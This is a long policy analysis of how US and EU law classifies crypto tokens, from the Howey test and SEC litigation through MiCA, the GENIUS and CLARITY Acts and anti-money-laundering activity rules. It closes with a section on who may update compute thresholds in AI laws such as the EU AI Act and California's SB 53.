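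But the Court also held in 1946 that an honest mistake about the law was no excuse. In dissent, Justice Felix Frankfurter pointed out that two courts had looked at the same facts and found no investment contract. He saw no sign that Congress wanted to cover every innocent transaction just because other people abused transactions of the same form. A company could therefore break the law by giving the wrong answer to a question on which judges disagreed.

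### The DAO report and the Hinman speech

The SEC's first major statement on tokens was an investigative report of July 2017 on The DAO, an investment fund that ran on software. In 2016, The DAO had sold tokens for about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to fund projects that token holders voted for. An attacker then exploited a flaw in the code and took about a third of the ether. The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities, because the founders and the people they had chosen decided which projects could go to a vote. It brought no charges, so the report served as a warning to other promoters.

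In June 2018 William Hinman, who ran the SEC division that reviews companies' disclosures, added in a speech that a token's status could change. Once a network was "sufficiently decentralized", he said, buyers would no longer be relying on a particular group to make it succeed, and sales of its token might no longer be securities transactions. This follows from Howey's last element, which requires that buyers rely on the efforts of a promoter or others. He thought ether was already decentralized enough.

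Hinman was giving his own view, not making a rule, and he didn't specify how much decentralisation was enough. If a token's founders have left but their old company still employs a third of the programmers and owns a fifth of the tokens, a lawyer could argue either side. Timothy Massad, who chaired the CFTC from 2014 to 2017, told senators in *Exploring Bipartisan Legislative Frameworks for Digital Assets* (2025) that decentralisation was hard to measure and a poor way to separate securities from commodities. He noted that supposedly decentralised services often have administrative keys that let somebody change the code or restrict access.

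### How Ripple's token got different answers

In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple, a payments company, over its sales of a token called XRP. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York reached different results for three categories of transaction. The court's October 2023 order in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ripple Labs, Inc* (2023) sets out those categories.

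| How Ripple distributed XRP | Value | Investment contract? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written contracts with institutions | $728 million | Yes | Buyers knew they were paying Ripple and expected it to raise XRP's value |
| Sales on exchanges | $757 million | No | Buyers couldn't tell whether they were paying Ripple or a stranger |
| Payments to employees and others | $609 million | No | Recipients didn't invest money |

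Suppose a hedge fund buys a million XRP from Ripple under a contract, and a teacher buys a thousand from Ripple through an exchange. On Torres's reasoning, only the fund has bought a security, even though the tokens are identical. This is consistent with Howey, where the same grove could be ordinary land or part of an investment. But it is an odd way to protect investors, because the fund can hire analysts and the teacher probably can't.

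Classifying each transaction also suits issuers better than exchanges. Ripple knew how it had made each sale, but an exchange has to decide whether to list a token at all, and it can't investigate what millions of buyers expected.

Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same New York court, rejected Torres's distinction 18 days later. His case concerned Terraform, whose dollar-linked token UST and companion token LUNA had collapsed in May 2022, wiping out about $40 billion. The company had advertised returns of up to 20% on UST deposited in one of its programs. Morrison Foerster (2023) quotes Rakoff as saying that "Howey makes no such distinction between purchasers". A promoter's public promises can persuade people just as easily whether they buy from the promoter or from a stranger.

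The rulings came at different stages of litigation, as Akin Gump points out. Rakoff had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, while Torres had a full record of evidence. That could explain different findings about what buyers expected, but not a disagreement about whether it matters how they bought the token. The SEC asked to appeal the Ripple ruling before the case ended, and Torres refused in October 2023.

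In March 2024 a third judge in the same court, Katherine Polk Failla, let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase, the largest US token exchange, go ahead (*Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc*, Failla 2024). Coinbase had more than 108 million customers and had not registered with the SEC as an exchange, broker or clearing agency. The SEC based its case on thirteen of the tokens Coinbase handled. Failla held that the transactions fell "comfortably" within the framework courts had used to identify securities for nearly eighty years. She also allowed a claim about staking, in which Coinbase pooled customers' tokens, committed them to help run blockchains, and kept 25% or 35% of the rewards. She dismissed the claim that Coinbase acted as a broker by offering software in which customers stored their own tokens.

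Duane Morris' *Coinbase Effort to Dismiss SEC Suit Falls Short* (2024) notes that Failla didn't directly contradict Torres. Failla held that courts couldn't exclude resales as a category, which left open whether any particular resale was a securities transaction. In January 2025 she allowed Coinbase to take the question to an appeals court before trial. The SEC, under new leadership, dropped the case the next month, saying it wanted to reform its approach and wasn't judging the merits. It dropped its case against another exchange, Binance, in May and closed several investigations without charges. In August the SEC and Ripple abandoned their appeals, so the two cases most likely to settle the disagreement both ended without an appeals court ruling on it.

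### The bill

| Case | Duration | Were the tokens securities? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC v. Ripple | December 2020 to August 2025 | Depended on the type of sale | $125 million penalty |
| SEC v. Terraform | February 2023 to June 2024 | Yes | $4.47 billion settlement with a bankrupt company |
| SEC v. Coinbase | June 2023 to February 2025 | No final decision | Dropped |
| Underwood v. Coinbase (private suit) | 2021 to the present | Not yet decided | Continues in part |

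The Terraform settlement is by far the largest sum, but little of it resulted from uncertainty about how to classify tokens. A jury found the company and its founder liable for fraud, and lying to investors would have been wrong however the tokens were classified. Khoshbin reports that Rakoff rejected the SEC's claims that Terraform had dealt in security-based swaps, so the SEC misjudged one category even in this case.

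The Ripple case is a better measure. The SEC had asked for almost $2 billion and got about 6% of that. Ripple's chief executive, Brad Garlinghouse, estimated in 2023 that the company's defence would cost $200 million, more than the eventual penalty. The case also affected Coinbase's customers. The exchange suspended trading in XRP in January 2021, a few weeks after the SEC sued, and didn't resume until Torres ruled two and a half years later, though customers could still move their XRP elsewhere.

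In the private suit, customers sued Coinbase in 2021 over 60 tokens that they say are unregistered securities, and nearly five years later the court still hadn't decided whether any of them was a security. Judge Paul Engelmayer (2026), in *Underwood v. Coinbase Global, Inc*, put that question off and first decided when buyers can sue Coinbase as a seller. He ruled that they can when it sells tokens from its own stock, but not when it matches one customer's order with another's. Sales from stock were about 0.03% of trading in those tokens, but they came to at least $178 million.

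At its 2023 pace, the SEC could not have classified the whole market through lawsuits. It had brought 24 cryptocurrency actions that year, a rate of about 40 a year, by the time Patterson Belknap wrote *SEC v. Ripple Labs* soon after the July ruling. Failla put the number of digital assets at more than 25,000. Even if every action had settled the status of ten tokens, the SEC would have needed about 60 years to classify them all. A ruling on one token guides the sellers of similar ones only if judges apply the same test in the same way.

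Uncertainty affected firms very differently. According to Massad, some institutions held back from investing, though projects that never started are hard to quantify. The prospect of a lawsuit made Coinbase cautious about XRP, but it still increased the number of tokens it listed from about 55 in April 2021 to about 254 in March 2023.

### FTX and the spot market

A token that isn't a security is usually a commodity. The CFTC decided that bitcoin was one when Massad chaired it. But the CFTC mainly regulates derivatives. In spot trading, people buy the commodity itself for immediate delivery. The CFTC can punish fraud and manipulation there, but it can't license exchanges or write everyday rules for them. An exchange that sold only bitcoin therefore had no federal market regulator. It had to follow rules against money laundering and usually needed state licences as a money transmitter. According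 to the Center for American Progress, those state rules mostly require a minimum net worth and security such as bonds, and limit investments. They gave traders much weaker protection than securities or derivatives law, in a market that reached $2.9 trillion in November 2021.

FTX, one of the largest exchanges, went bankrupt in November 2022. It had let Alameda Research, a trading firm under the same owner, use customers' deposits, and about $8 billion was missing when customers tried to withdraw their money. A court sentenced FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison in March 2024 (Schwartz, 2024, *Coinbase's path to legal victory against the SEC looks murky*).

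A US spot regulator might not have prevented this, because the main exchange operated from the Bahamas and officially turned American customers away. But customers did much better at two regulated parts of the group. LedgerX, a CFTC-supervised derivatives exchange, stayed out of bankruptcy with its customers' money intact. FTX's Japanese subsidiary, which had to keep customers' assets separate from its own, let customers start withdrawing in February 2023. These businesses are limited evidence because they were far smaller than the main exchange, but both were subject to rules against what went wrong elsewhere in the group.

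Other abuses were common. *Digital Asset Regulation* (Werbach, 2023) cites a 2019 study that found about 95% of the trading volume on lightly regulated foreign exchanges was fake. People also filed nearly 7,000 complaints about cryptocurrency scams with the Federal Trade Commission between October 2020 and May 2021, reporting a median loss of $1,900. Scams were already illegal, so better definitions alone wouldn't have stopped them. A regulator with the power to inspect exchanges would have been more likely to notice fake trades or missing deposits.

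### Unclear law or unwilling firms?

The industry blamed unclear law. According to Akin Gump's *Coinbase Court Embraces 'Ecosystem' Approach to Identifying Crypto-Asset Securities*, Coinbase argued that the SEC had cleared the registration document for its shares in 2021, which let it list on the stock market. Two years later the SEC sued Coinbase over the same business. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, attributes the confusion to tokens themselves, which people can adapt to any use and which therefore fit badly into a system that relies on sharp distinctions between activities. He thinks policymakers should start from their goals instead of inherited categories.

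The Center for American Progress thought the law was already clear and that many calls for clarity were ploys to avoid regulation. The SEC had been warning since 2017 that some tokens were securities, and Rakoff and Failla rejected the argument that companies hadn't had fair notice. In 2019, Coinbase and other firms set up a council to score tokens from 1 to 5 on how closely they resembled securities. The firms evidently understood the test well enough to apply it, though their use of a five-point scale suggests they often couldn't reach a yes-or-no answer.

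Each explanation fits part of the market. A company that sold tokens directly to the public to fund a network had little excuse after the DAO report. The legal status of resales on exchanges was uncertain, because judges who knew the test well disagreed about it. The law on spot trading in bitcoin was reasonably clear, but it gave no federal agency the power to license the exchanges.

That gap made winning the dispute over classification much more valuable. If an exchange could show that its tokens weren't securities, it escaped the SEC's rules and faced no comparable rules from the CFTC. If both agencies had required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate, customers would have had that protection no matter how the courts classified the tokens.

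Massad proposed something close to this in February 2025, before Congress and the SEC turned to new categories. The CFTC would oversee any platform that traded bitcoin or ether, and its rules would apply to every token listed there. Officials could easily identify such platforms, and Massad knew of no significant platform that listed neither token. The agencies would still have to decide which tokens were securities and move those to securities platforms, but the rules would protect customers' deposits in the meantime.

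## Did new categories or activity rules settle the digital-asset disputes?

To settle disputes over tokens, some governments have written new legal categories so that issuers can look up what kind of token they have. Others have put duties on anyone who exchanges, transfers or holds tokens for customers, whatever people call the tokens.

### Europe's three classes

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied in full since December 2024, sorts most tokens into three classes. An e-money token is meant to hold a stable value by tracking one official currency, such as the euro. An asset-referenced token is meant to hold a stable value by tracking something else, such as gold or a mix of currencies. The third class covers all other tokens under MiCA, including utility tokens, which only give access to a good or service from the issuer. Only a bank or a licensed e-money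 institution may issue an e-money token, and it must redeem the token at face value on request. A company that offers a token in the third class to the public mostly just has to publish a white paper describing it.

Unlike an American judge applying Howey, a judge applying MiCA doesn't have to work out whether buyers were relying on a promoter. But MiCA leaves out tokens that count as financial instruments under older EU law, such as digital shares, so somebody first has to decide whether a token is one. Member states have written that definition into national law differently, so the same token can be a financial instrument in one country and fall under MiCA in another.

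MiCA also leaves out unique tokens. Suppose an artist sells 10,000 cartoon portraits that differ only in their hats. Each has its own serial number, but under MiCA's preamble a serial number alone doesn't make a token unique, and a large series suggests that the tokens are interchangeable. Lawyers could still disagree about whether the hats differ enough to make each token unique.

Some businesses fall into two categories at once. A company that transfers e-money tokens for customers may need two licences for the same transfer, one for a crypto-asset service under MiCA and one for a payment service under a separate EU law. In June 2025 the European Banking Authority advised national regulators not to insist on the payment licence until March 2026.

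Getting the category wrong does less harm in Europe than in the United States, because MiCA regulates activities too. It lists ten services, including running a trading platform, giving advice and holding tokens for customers. A company that holds bitcoin for customers needs the same authorisation as one that holds a euro stablecoin, and both must keep customers' tokens separate from their own. If a token turns out to be a financial instrument, the older rules on investment firms protect customers' assets instead.

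### The GENIUS Act

In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which created a category for one kind of token, the payment stablecoin. According to the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), a payment stablecoin is a token for making payments that its issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of money. The token is not a security if its issuer is a bank subsidiary or other company with the right American licence. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

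This category is easy to apply because it depends largely on whether the issuer has a licence, which anyone can check. A similar token from an unlicensed issuer may be a security, depending on the facts. Terraform's UST wouldn't have qualified, because holders could redeem it only for another of the company's tokens.

The new dispute is about interest. The act bars issuers from paying holders interest or yield just for holding a stablecoin. Suppose a customer keeps $10,000 of a stablecoin at an exchange. The issuer shares its investment income with the exchange, and the exchange pays the customer a 4% "reward", or $400 a year. The customer has received something very like interest, though not from the issuer. Banks, which fear losing deposits, asked Congress to close this gap. Exchanges reply that Congress chose to restrict only issuers.

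### The CLARITY Act

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, would divide oversight of the rest of the market between the CFTC and the SEC. The version the House passed in July 2025 defines a digital commodity as a token that is intrinsically linked to a blockchain and gets its value from the use of that blockchain. The CFTC would regulate trading in these tokens, while the SEC would keep some authority over companies that sold them to raise money.

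Those companies would have extra duties, such as publishing regular reports, until their blockchain was "mature", meaning that no person or group under common control controlled it. Under the House bill, a mature blockchain has to work, have open code, and apply its rules automatically. Nobody can have the power to change the rules alone or hold 20% or more of the tokens. A company could certify that its blockchain met these requirements, and the certification would stand unless the SEC objected within 60 days.

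Ownership is the easiest item to measure, but it can understate a founder's influence. A founder with 24% of the tokens could sell a fifth of them to an old friend and drop to about 19%. If the friend always votes with the founder, the founder has as much influence as before, but the SEC would have to show the two were acting under common control.

*Written Statement of Timothy G. Massad* (2025) called the bill's standards for control lax and hard to measure. Massad also objected that a company could use the bill's fundraising exemption if it merely intended to build a mature blockchain, with little consequence if it never did. He found the central definitions partly circular because the bill excludes most securities from "digital commodity" but also rewrites "security" to exclude digital commodities that companies sell through investment contracts.

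The best argument for the bill is that the present rules depend on who is president. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) notes that the SEC policed the industry aggressively under President Biden and radically changed course under President Trump. A company planning a ten-year project would reasonably prefer a statute to an agency's current view. Opponents thought the bill's rules were too lenient. They also thought the industry wanted a larger role for the CFTC, a much smaller agency than the SEC, to avoid scrutiny, which industry executives denied.

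On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). By then the text had grown from the 236 pages that Massad criticised to more than 600. The bill was still awaiting action on 22 October (EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026)), and it will lapse in January if Congress hasn't passed it by then.

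### The SEC's five categories

In March 2026, without waiting for Congress, the SEC published an interpretation that sorts tokens into five categories. The CFTC agreed to apply its own statute consistently with that interpretation.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Is the token itself a security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | Tokens that people need in order to use or run a working blockchain | Bitcoin, ether, XRP | No |
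| Digital collectible | Art, game items, meme coins | CryptoPunks | No |
| Digital tool | Tickets, memberships, identity badges | Ethereum Name Service domain names | No |
| Stablecoin | Tokens designed to track something such as the dollar | Payment stablecoins | Depends on the token |
| Digital security | Shares, bonds and other securities in token form | A tokenized share | Yes |

Solana and Cardano were among the thirteen tokens in the SEC's case against Coinbase, but the agency now names both as digital commodities. It also names LBRY Credits, although it won a case in 2022 against the company that sold them. The LBRY ruling and the new classification conflict less than they seem to, because the court decided that the company's sales were investment contracts, and the SEC now separates the token from the promises that came with it. The Supreme Court similarly separated Howey's orange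 groves from the scheme for selling them.

The SEC and CFTC admit that some tokens may fit none of the categories and others more than one. Fan Tokens, which sports clubs sell to supporters, are listed as collectibles, but according to the release they could also be tools. People fight over a boundary when the duties on each side are very different, so nobody is likely to go to court over this one, because neither category is a security.

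That sort of boundary now depends on the issuer's promises. A digital commodity comes under securities law if the issuer sells it by promising "essential managerial efforts" from which buyers would reasonably expect to profit. Securities law stops applying once the issuer has kept those promises or clearly abandoned them. An issuer that promised to decentralize its network is judged by its own definition of decentralization, so a modest definition is easier to meet.

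Detailed promises are more likely to create an investment contract than vague ones. A company that sells tokens by presenting a budget, a list of engineers and a launch date has probably sold a security, while one that promises only to "change finance forever" probably hasn't. According to the SEC, buyers can't reasonably expect profits from a plan that doesn't exist. But buyers may need more protection from the second company, and its lawyers now have a reason to keep its plans vague.

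Resales are still hard to classify. If a buyer on an exchange would reasonably expect the issuer's promises to come with the token, the resale is a securities transaction too. Mondaq's *SEC Clarifies the Application of Federal Securities Laws to Crypto Assets* lists this "traveling investment contract" among the questions the interpretation left open, along with decentralization. Judges Torres and Rakoff disagreed about much the same question in 2023. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said the interpretation would end more than a decade of uncertainty, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Clarifies Application of Securities Laws to Cryptoassets* (2026). It may do so for bitcoin, but an exchange considering a new token still has to read the issuer's promises and guess how buyers understand them.

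In August the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, a set of rules that would help settle when a token stops being subject to an investment contract. That would happen once the issuer filed a form certifying that it had finished or permanently stopped the work it promised. The SEC could still challenge the certification, according to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026). New exemptions from registration would also let issuers raise up to $5 million over four years, or up to $75 million a year, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026).

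The law firm Davis Polk notes that the proposal contains no exemption for exchanges, brokers or dealers that handle a token before the issuer certifies. The proposal also leaves "investment contract" undefined and subject to the Howey test, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed SEC Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026). SEC staff were still meeting about it in November, according to the comment file for the SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026).

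Digital securities have produced a different dispute, over whether people who trade tokenized shares must follow all the usual rules. Everyone agrees that these shares are securities. In September the SEC let certain projects support trading in tokenized stocks for five years without registering as exchanges or dealers (Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading*). The securities industry's trade body, SIFMA (2025), had argued that tokenized securities must stay under the same core principles as conventional ones. Atkins now wants formal rules in the coming months, according to CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026).

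### Rules for whoever moves the money

US rules against money laundering have covered tokens since 2013 without much argument over what kind of asset they are. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) regulates money transmitters, businesses that accept money "or other value that substitutes for currency" from one person and send it to another person or place. Transmitters must register, keep records and report suspicious transactions. In March 2013, FinCEN issued guidance applying these rules to businesses that exchange virtual currencies, or that issue and can redeem them. Someone who buys bitcoin to pay for a sofa isn't a transmitter. In May 2019, FinCEN issued further guidance on particular businesses, such as bitcoin cash machines and online wallets, and explained that a token's label makes no difference to whether the rules apply.

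Ripple's history shows how much easier it can be to apply an activity rule than to classify an asset. In May 2015, Ripple and a subsidiary agreed to pay FinCEN $700,000, partly for selling XRP without registering as a money services business. FinCEN didn't need to decide whether XRP was a security. The SEC's later lawsuit over that question took more than four years.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, takes a similar approach. Since 2019 its standards have required countries to license or register virtual asset service providers, which it defines as businesses that do any of five things for other people:

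- exchange virtual assets for ordinary money
- exchange one virtual asset for another
- transfer virtual assets
- keep or manage virtual assets, or the means of controlling them
- provide financial services connected with an issuer's sale of a virtual asset

Britain is extending the method beyond money laundering. From 25 October 2027, companies will need authorisation to issue stablecoins, run a trading platform, deal in tokens, arrange deals or safeguard tokens for customers, among other activities. The safeguarding rules will cover tokenized securities as well as other tokens, so a customer's protection against a dishonest custodian won't depend on which kind she bought.

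All these rules still define the asset. The FATF's "virtual asset" is a digital representation of value that people can trade or transfer, and use for payment or investment. A token that serves as a concert ticket usually isn't a virtual asset, but it might become one if speculators start trading tickets for a sold-out tour. The FATF excludes securities because its other standards already cover them. This exclusion causes few problems, since businesses dealing in securities must also check their customers.

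The method works well against money laundering because the same duty makes sense for almost anything valuable. A business that sends $10,000 for a stranger should find out who the stranger is, whether it sends dollars, bitcoin or shares. The method works less well for disclosure. A company that sells tokens to pay for a new network has accounts and plans that buyers would want to see, but bitcoin has no company behind it to publish any. The same disclosure requirements would be useless for one of them, so a disclosure law has to distinguish between the two somehow.

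### Who runs a decentralized service?

Activity rules can only apply to someone who performs the activity. Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, whether a company is a money transmitter depends on who controls the money. A company that stores customers' tokens and can send them is a transmitter, while one that only supplies wallet software and leaves customers with the keys that authorise transfers generally isn't.

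The Tornado Cash case tested a similar distinction in criminal law. Tornado Cash pooled people's ether so that outsiders couldn't easily trace who had paid whom, and its core code ran on the Ethereum blockchain, where nobody could alter it. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of its developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Storm's lawyers argued that he never controlled users' money, while prosecutors argued that he and his partners had built and run a business around the code and profited from it. The two sides disagreed about who was transmitting the money, and that question didn't depend on whether ether was a security.

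Other regulators have also left this question open. Under FATF guidance, people who keep control or sufficient influence over a supposedly decentralized service may count as its providers. MiCA's preamble excludes services that are fully decentralized and have no intermediary. In both cases an official has to decide how much influence someone has over a particular service, which is close to the question the CLARITY Act's maturity test was meant to answer.

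Even where an intermediary exists, its duties cover only some of a token's transfers. Massad told senators in February 2025 that the FATF's "Travel Rule", which makes businesses collect and share information about senders and recipients, extends regulation by only one "hop" at best. If an exchange sends stablecoins to Ann's own wallet, and Ann sends them to Ben, who sends them to Carl, the exchange may know who Ann is, but no business has to check Ben or Carl.

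Software that connects users to these services is also in dispute. Consensys, which makes a popular wallet, told the SEC that it cannot practically tell which of hundreds of thousands of tokens are securities. It wants a safe harbour for software that leaves users in control of their own tokens. SEC staff have taken a similar view of programs that only turn a user's instructions into a form a blockchain can process, according to the DeFi Education Fund's letter in the SEC's *Crypto Task Force Written Input*. Coin Center (2026), an advocacy group, says that a truly decentralized network has no sponsor to apply for an exemption, so only a general rule can help it.

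### Massad's proposal

Timothy Massad and Jay Clayton, who chaired the SEC when it sued Ripple, developed a plan for platforms that trade bitcoin or ether. Massad gave the fullest version to a Senate committee in July 2025. It would also cover brokers and dealers, but not businesses the SEC or CFTC already regulated as securities or derivatives firms. Small firms could be exempt. The rules would require platforms to protect customers' assets, prevent fraud and manipulation, disclose adequate information, manage conflicts of interest and keep records.

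Massad contrasts his plan, which covers every token on a platform, with the 2025 version of the CLARITY Act, which would have let platforms list unregulated tokens beside regulated ones. That version also didn't require platforms to hold all the tokens they recorded as belonging to customers, and failing to hold them all was one of the abuses at FTX.

Congress would set general principles for identifying which tokens are securities, such as whether the token represents an interest in a business, whether the seller is raising capital, and whether a continuing issuer exists that could provide information. The SEC and CFTC would turn these into detailed rules, preferably together, and jointly supervise an industry-funded body that would enforce the rules on platforms. That body could also give the first answer when a company asked how to classify a new token. If the agencies disagreed, the Treasury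 Secretary could decide.

Massad expects this to make classification matter less, because a token that isn't a security would no longer be almost unregulated. His proposal resembles the CFTC's power since 1992 to exempt contracts without classifying them, but it would also add duties. He points out that courts already consider other regulation. In *Marine Bank v. Weaver* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a bank's certificate of deposit wasn't a security, partly because federal banking law already protected its holder.

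That precedent also supports the worry that the plan would weaken securities law. If a judge is less likely to call something a security when other rules apply, new rules for platforms could lead courts to find fewer securities. A company selling tokens to the public might then not have to publish accounts, and buyers would be protected only against a dishonest exchange. Massad would require disclosure under the new rules and could give the SEC the first chance to classify any token. Those safeguards would help only if the new disclosure rules required nearly as much from issuers as securities law does. SIFMA wasn't responding to Massad, but its demand for the same core principles would be a sensible condition for his plan.

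By contrast, Republican senators including Tim Scott and Cynthia Lummis called in their June 2025 principles for a line between digital securities and commodities "fixed in statute", to make the law predictable. Under Massad's plan, a company would have to wait for officials to classify its token, though it would at least know the trading rules in the meantime.

The Blockchain Association, an industry group, warned that under a proposal other than Massad's, a broad reading of "intermediary" would absurdly require companies such as Bloomberg and Equinix to register as exchanges or brokers (FindKnowDo's *Blockchain Association Objects to Proposal for Regulating Tokenized Markets*). Massad's plan could have the same problem, since it covers platforms that trade "or otherwise deal" in bitcoin or ether, along with "certain other intermediaries". A café that accepts bitcoin and sells it every Friday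 arguably deals in it. The plan's exemption for small firms would cover the café, but not a large company that only supplies software or rents out servers. For such companies, Congress would have to say whether "deal" requires control of customers' assets.

The plan can also miss some platforms. A platform that listed only meme coins would avoid the trigger, although Massad would let Congress add to the trigger other tokens that people agree aren't securities. He would regulate centralized platforms first and have the agencies study the rest, but he wouldn't give decentralized services a broad exemption.

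### Which disputes ended?

The clearest success is the licensed payment stablecoin. Once the GENIUS Act is in force, nobody will need to apply the Howey test to decide whether one is a security. The duties of ordinary exchanges under anti-money-laundering rules were settled even earlier. Businesses that hold and send customers' tokens have known since 2013 that they must register under those rules.

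The SEC considers the dispute over the largest tokens settled, but its interpretation doesn't bind courts, and the customers suing Coinbase can still ask a judge to apply the Howey test. For newer tokens, the dispute is now about whether the issuer has finished the promised work rather than what the token is. That is a better question because an issuer can settle much of it by publishing clear milestones, but the interpretation also rewards issuers that promise nothing definite.

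Neither remedy has closed the gap that FTX exposed, because an exchange that sells only bitcoin for immediate delivery still needs no licence from the SEC or the CFTC. The main bill to regulate such exchanges also tried to classify nearly every token and failed in the Senate.

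## Who should be able to move the line, and how fast?

The SEC sorted tokens into new categories in March 2026 without waiting for Congress. Whether an AI regulator could change a compute threshold as quickly depends on who the law allows to change it. A poor first definition does much less damage if someone can correct it within months. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months. A threshold that was right when officials proposed it would be too high by a factor of about 1.6 if it took effect six months later, 2.5 after a year and 16 after three years.

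### Brussels and Sacramento

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold and add to its benchmarks when algorithms or hardware improve. It does this through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, such as an unusually efficient one, without changing the threshold for other models. That model's developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

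Only the California Legislature can change SB 53's definitions. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with an annual report from the Department of Technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this among changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. In a draft quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, the state's own expert advisers had wanted thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification".

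A reasonable objection to the original arrangement was that the Attorney General, who enforces the act, would also have decided whom it covered. But legislators could have given that power to the Department of Technology instead. The vetoed SB 1047 had kept enforcement separate by having a different agency update the compute threshold every year.

| Law or bill | Who can move the line | What they can change |
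|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | The compute threshold, the benchmarks and the status of single models |
| SB 53 | The Legislature, after yearly advice | Anything |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The compute threshold, but not the $100 million minimum training cost |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | A Commerce Department official | The thresholds, but only upwards |

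The Department of Technology's first report is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed in August 2026. The department doesn't appear to have published its report or recommendations by early December either.

The California Department of Technology's public comment period ended on 1 June, before the Hugging Face break-in and six months before Sam McCandlish disclosed how little compute most of the year's Claude models had used. Officials can still consider both, because the act requires them to assess recent evidence, but commenters couldn't. The act also calls for advice on only three terms: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It leaves out "critical safety incident", although the definition of that term may be why the break-in fell outside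 the law.

Even a good recommendation will take a long time to have any effect. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), California bills usually take effect the following January unless two thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent or the state finds another route. If the department recommends 10^25 FLOP on 1 January 2027 and the Legislature agrees that year, the new threshold will ordinarily apply from January 2028. By then, at the nine-month rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance will have fallen to less than a quarter of what it was when the comments closed.

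The state can get advice much faster than that. Governor Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, asking for recommendations on shutdown powers, outside verification and incident reporting by 16 November. He published them two days after the deadline. Those recommendations are separate from the review of definitions, and most of them would also need legislation.

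### What Congress can delegate

A federal agency that wants to change a definition must normally publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, then wait 30 to 60 days after issuing the final rule. The process takes several months to several years, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Agencies can sometimes act first and take comments afterwards, as the Commerce Department did with its November chip rule. Congress can shorten the process by statute or set a deadline for the final rule.

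The agency then has to defend its definition in court. Before 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now follow an agency's reading only if it persuades them.

The Institute gives the example of the term "small electric motor", which the Department of Energy decided in 2010 covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today the court would choose the better of the two definitions itself, unless it found that Congress had implicitly left the definition to the department. "Frontier" is at least as vague as "small", so an agency that set a compute threshold without express authority could expect a similar lawsuit.

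Congress can largely avoid this problem by stating in the law that the agency may define the term and update the definition. But if the law lets the agency change only the compute threshold, the agency can't switch to another measure when compute stops being a useful one. US export controls on supercomputers had this difficulty in the 1990s. They set a limit in millions of theoretical operations per second, and the Clinton administration had to keep revising it as ordinary computers became faster. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

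A very broad power carries its own legal risks. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand its legislative power to an agency, but it can let the agency make rules if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This test is easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. When the Institute was writing, some commentators expected the Court to adopt a stricter test. The Court declined in June 2025, when it upheld a telecommunications subsidy fund in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

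The major questions doctrine is a more serious obstacle. Courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. If a statute let an agency "update technical definitions", and the agency used that phrase to require thousands of software companies to get licenses, a court might well decide that Congress hadn't clearly authorized anything so large.

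The Institute suggests pairing a general definition in the statute with a detailed one that an agency has express permission to revise. For advanced AI, Congress could describe the dangers it is worried about, set an initial threshold, and let the agency change both the threshold's value and what it measures after considering listed factors. The statute should give more guidance when more depends on the definition, because courts tolerate less discretion when an agency's power is greater. A definition that determines who must publish a report therefore needs less detail than one that determines who may release a model.

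These doctrines limit federal agencies, so they don't explain why California took the power away from its Attorney General.

### A FINRA for AI

Several proposals in 2026 would have a private body write the rules for AI developers. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokers and dealers under the SEC's supervision. The industry pays for FINRA, and firms that deal with the public generally have to join.

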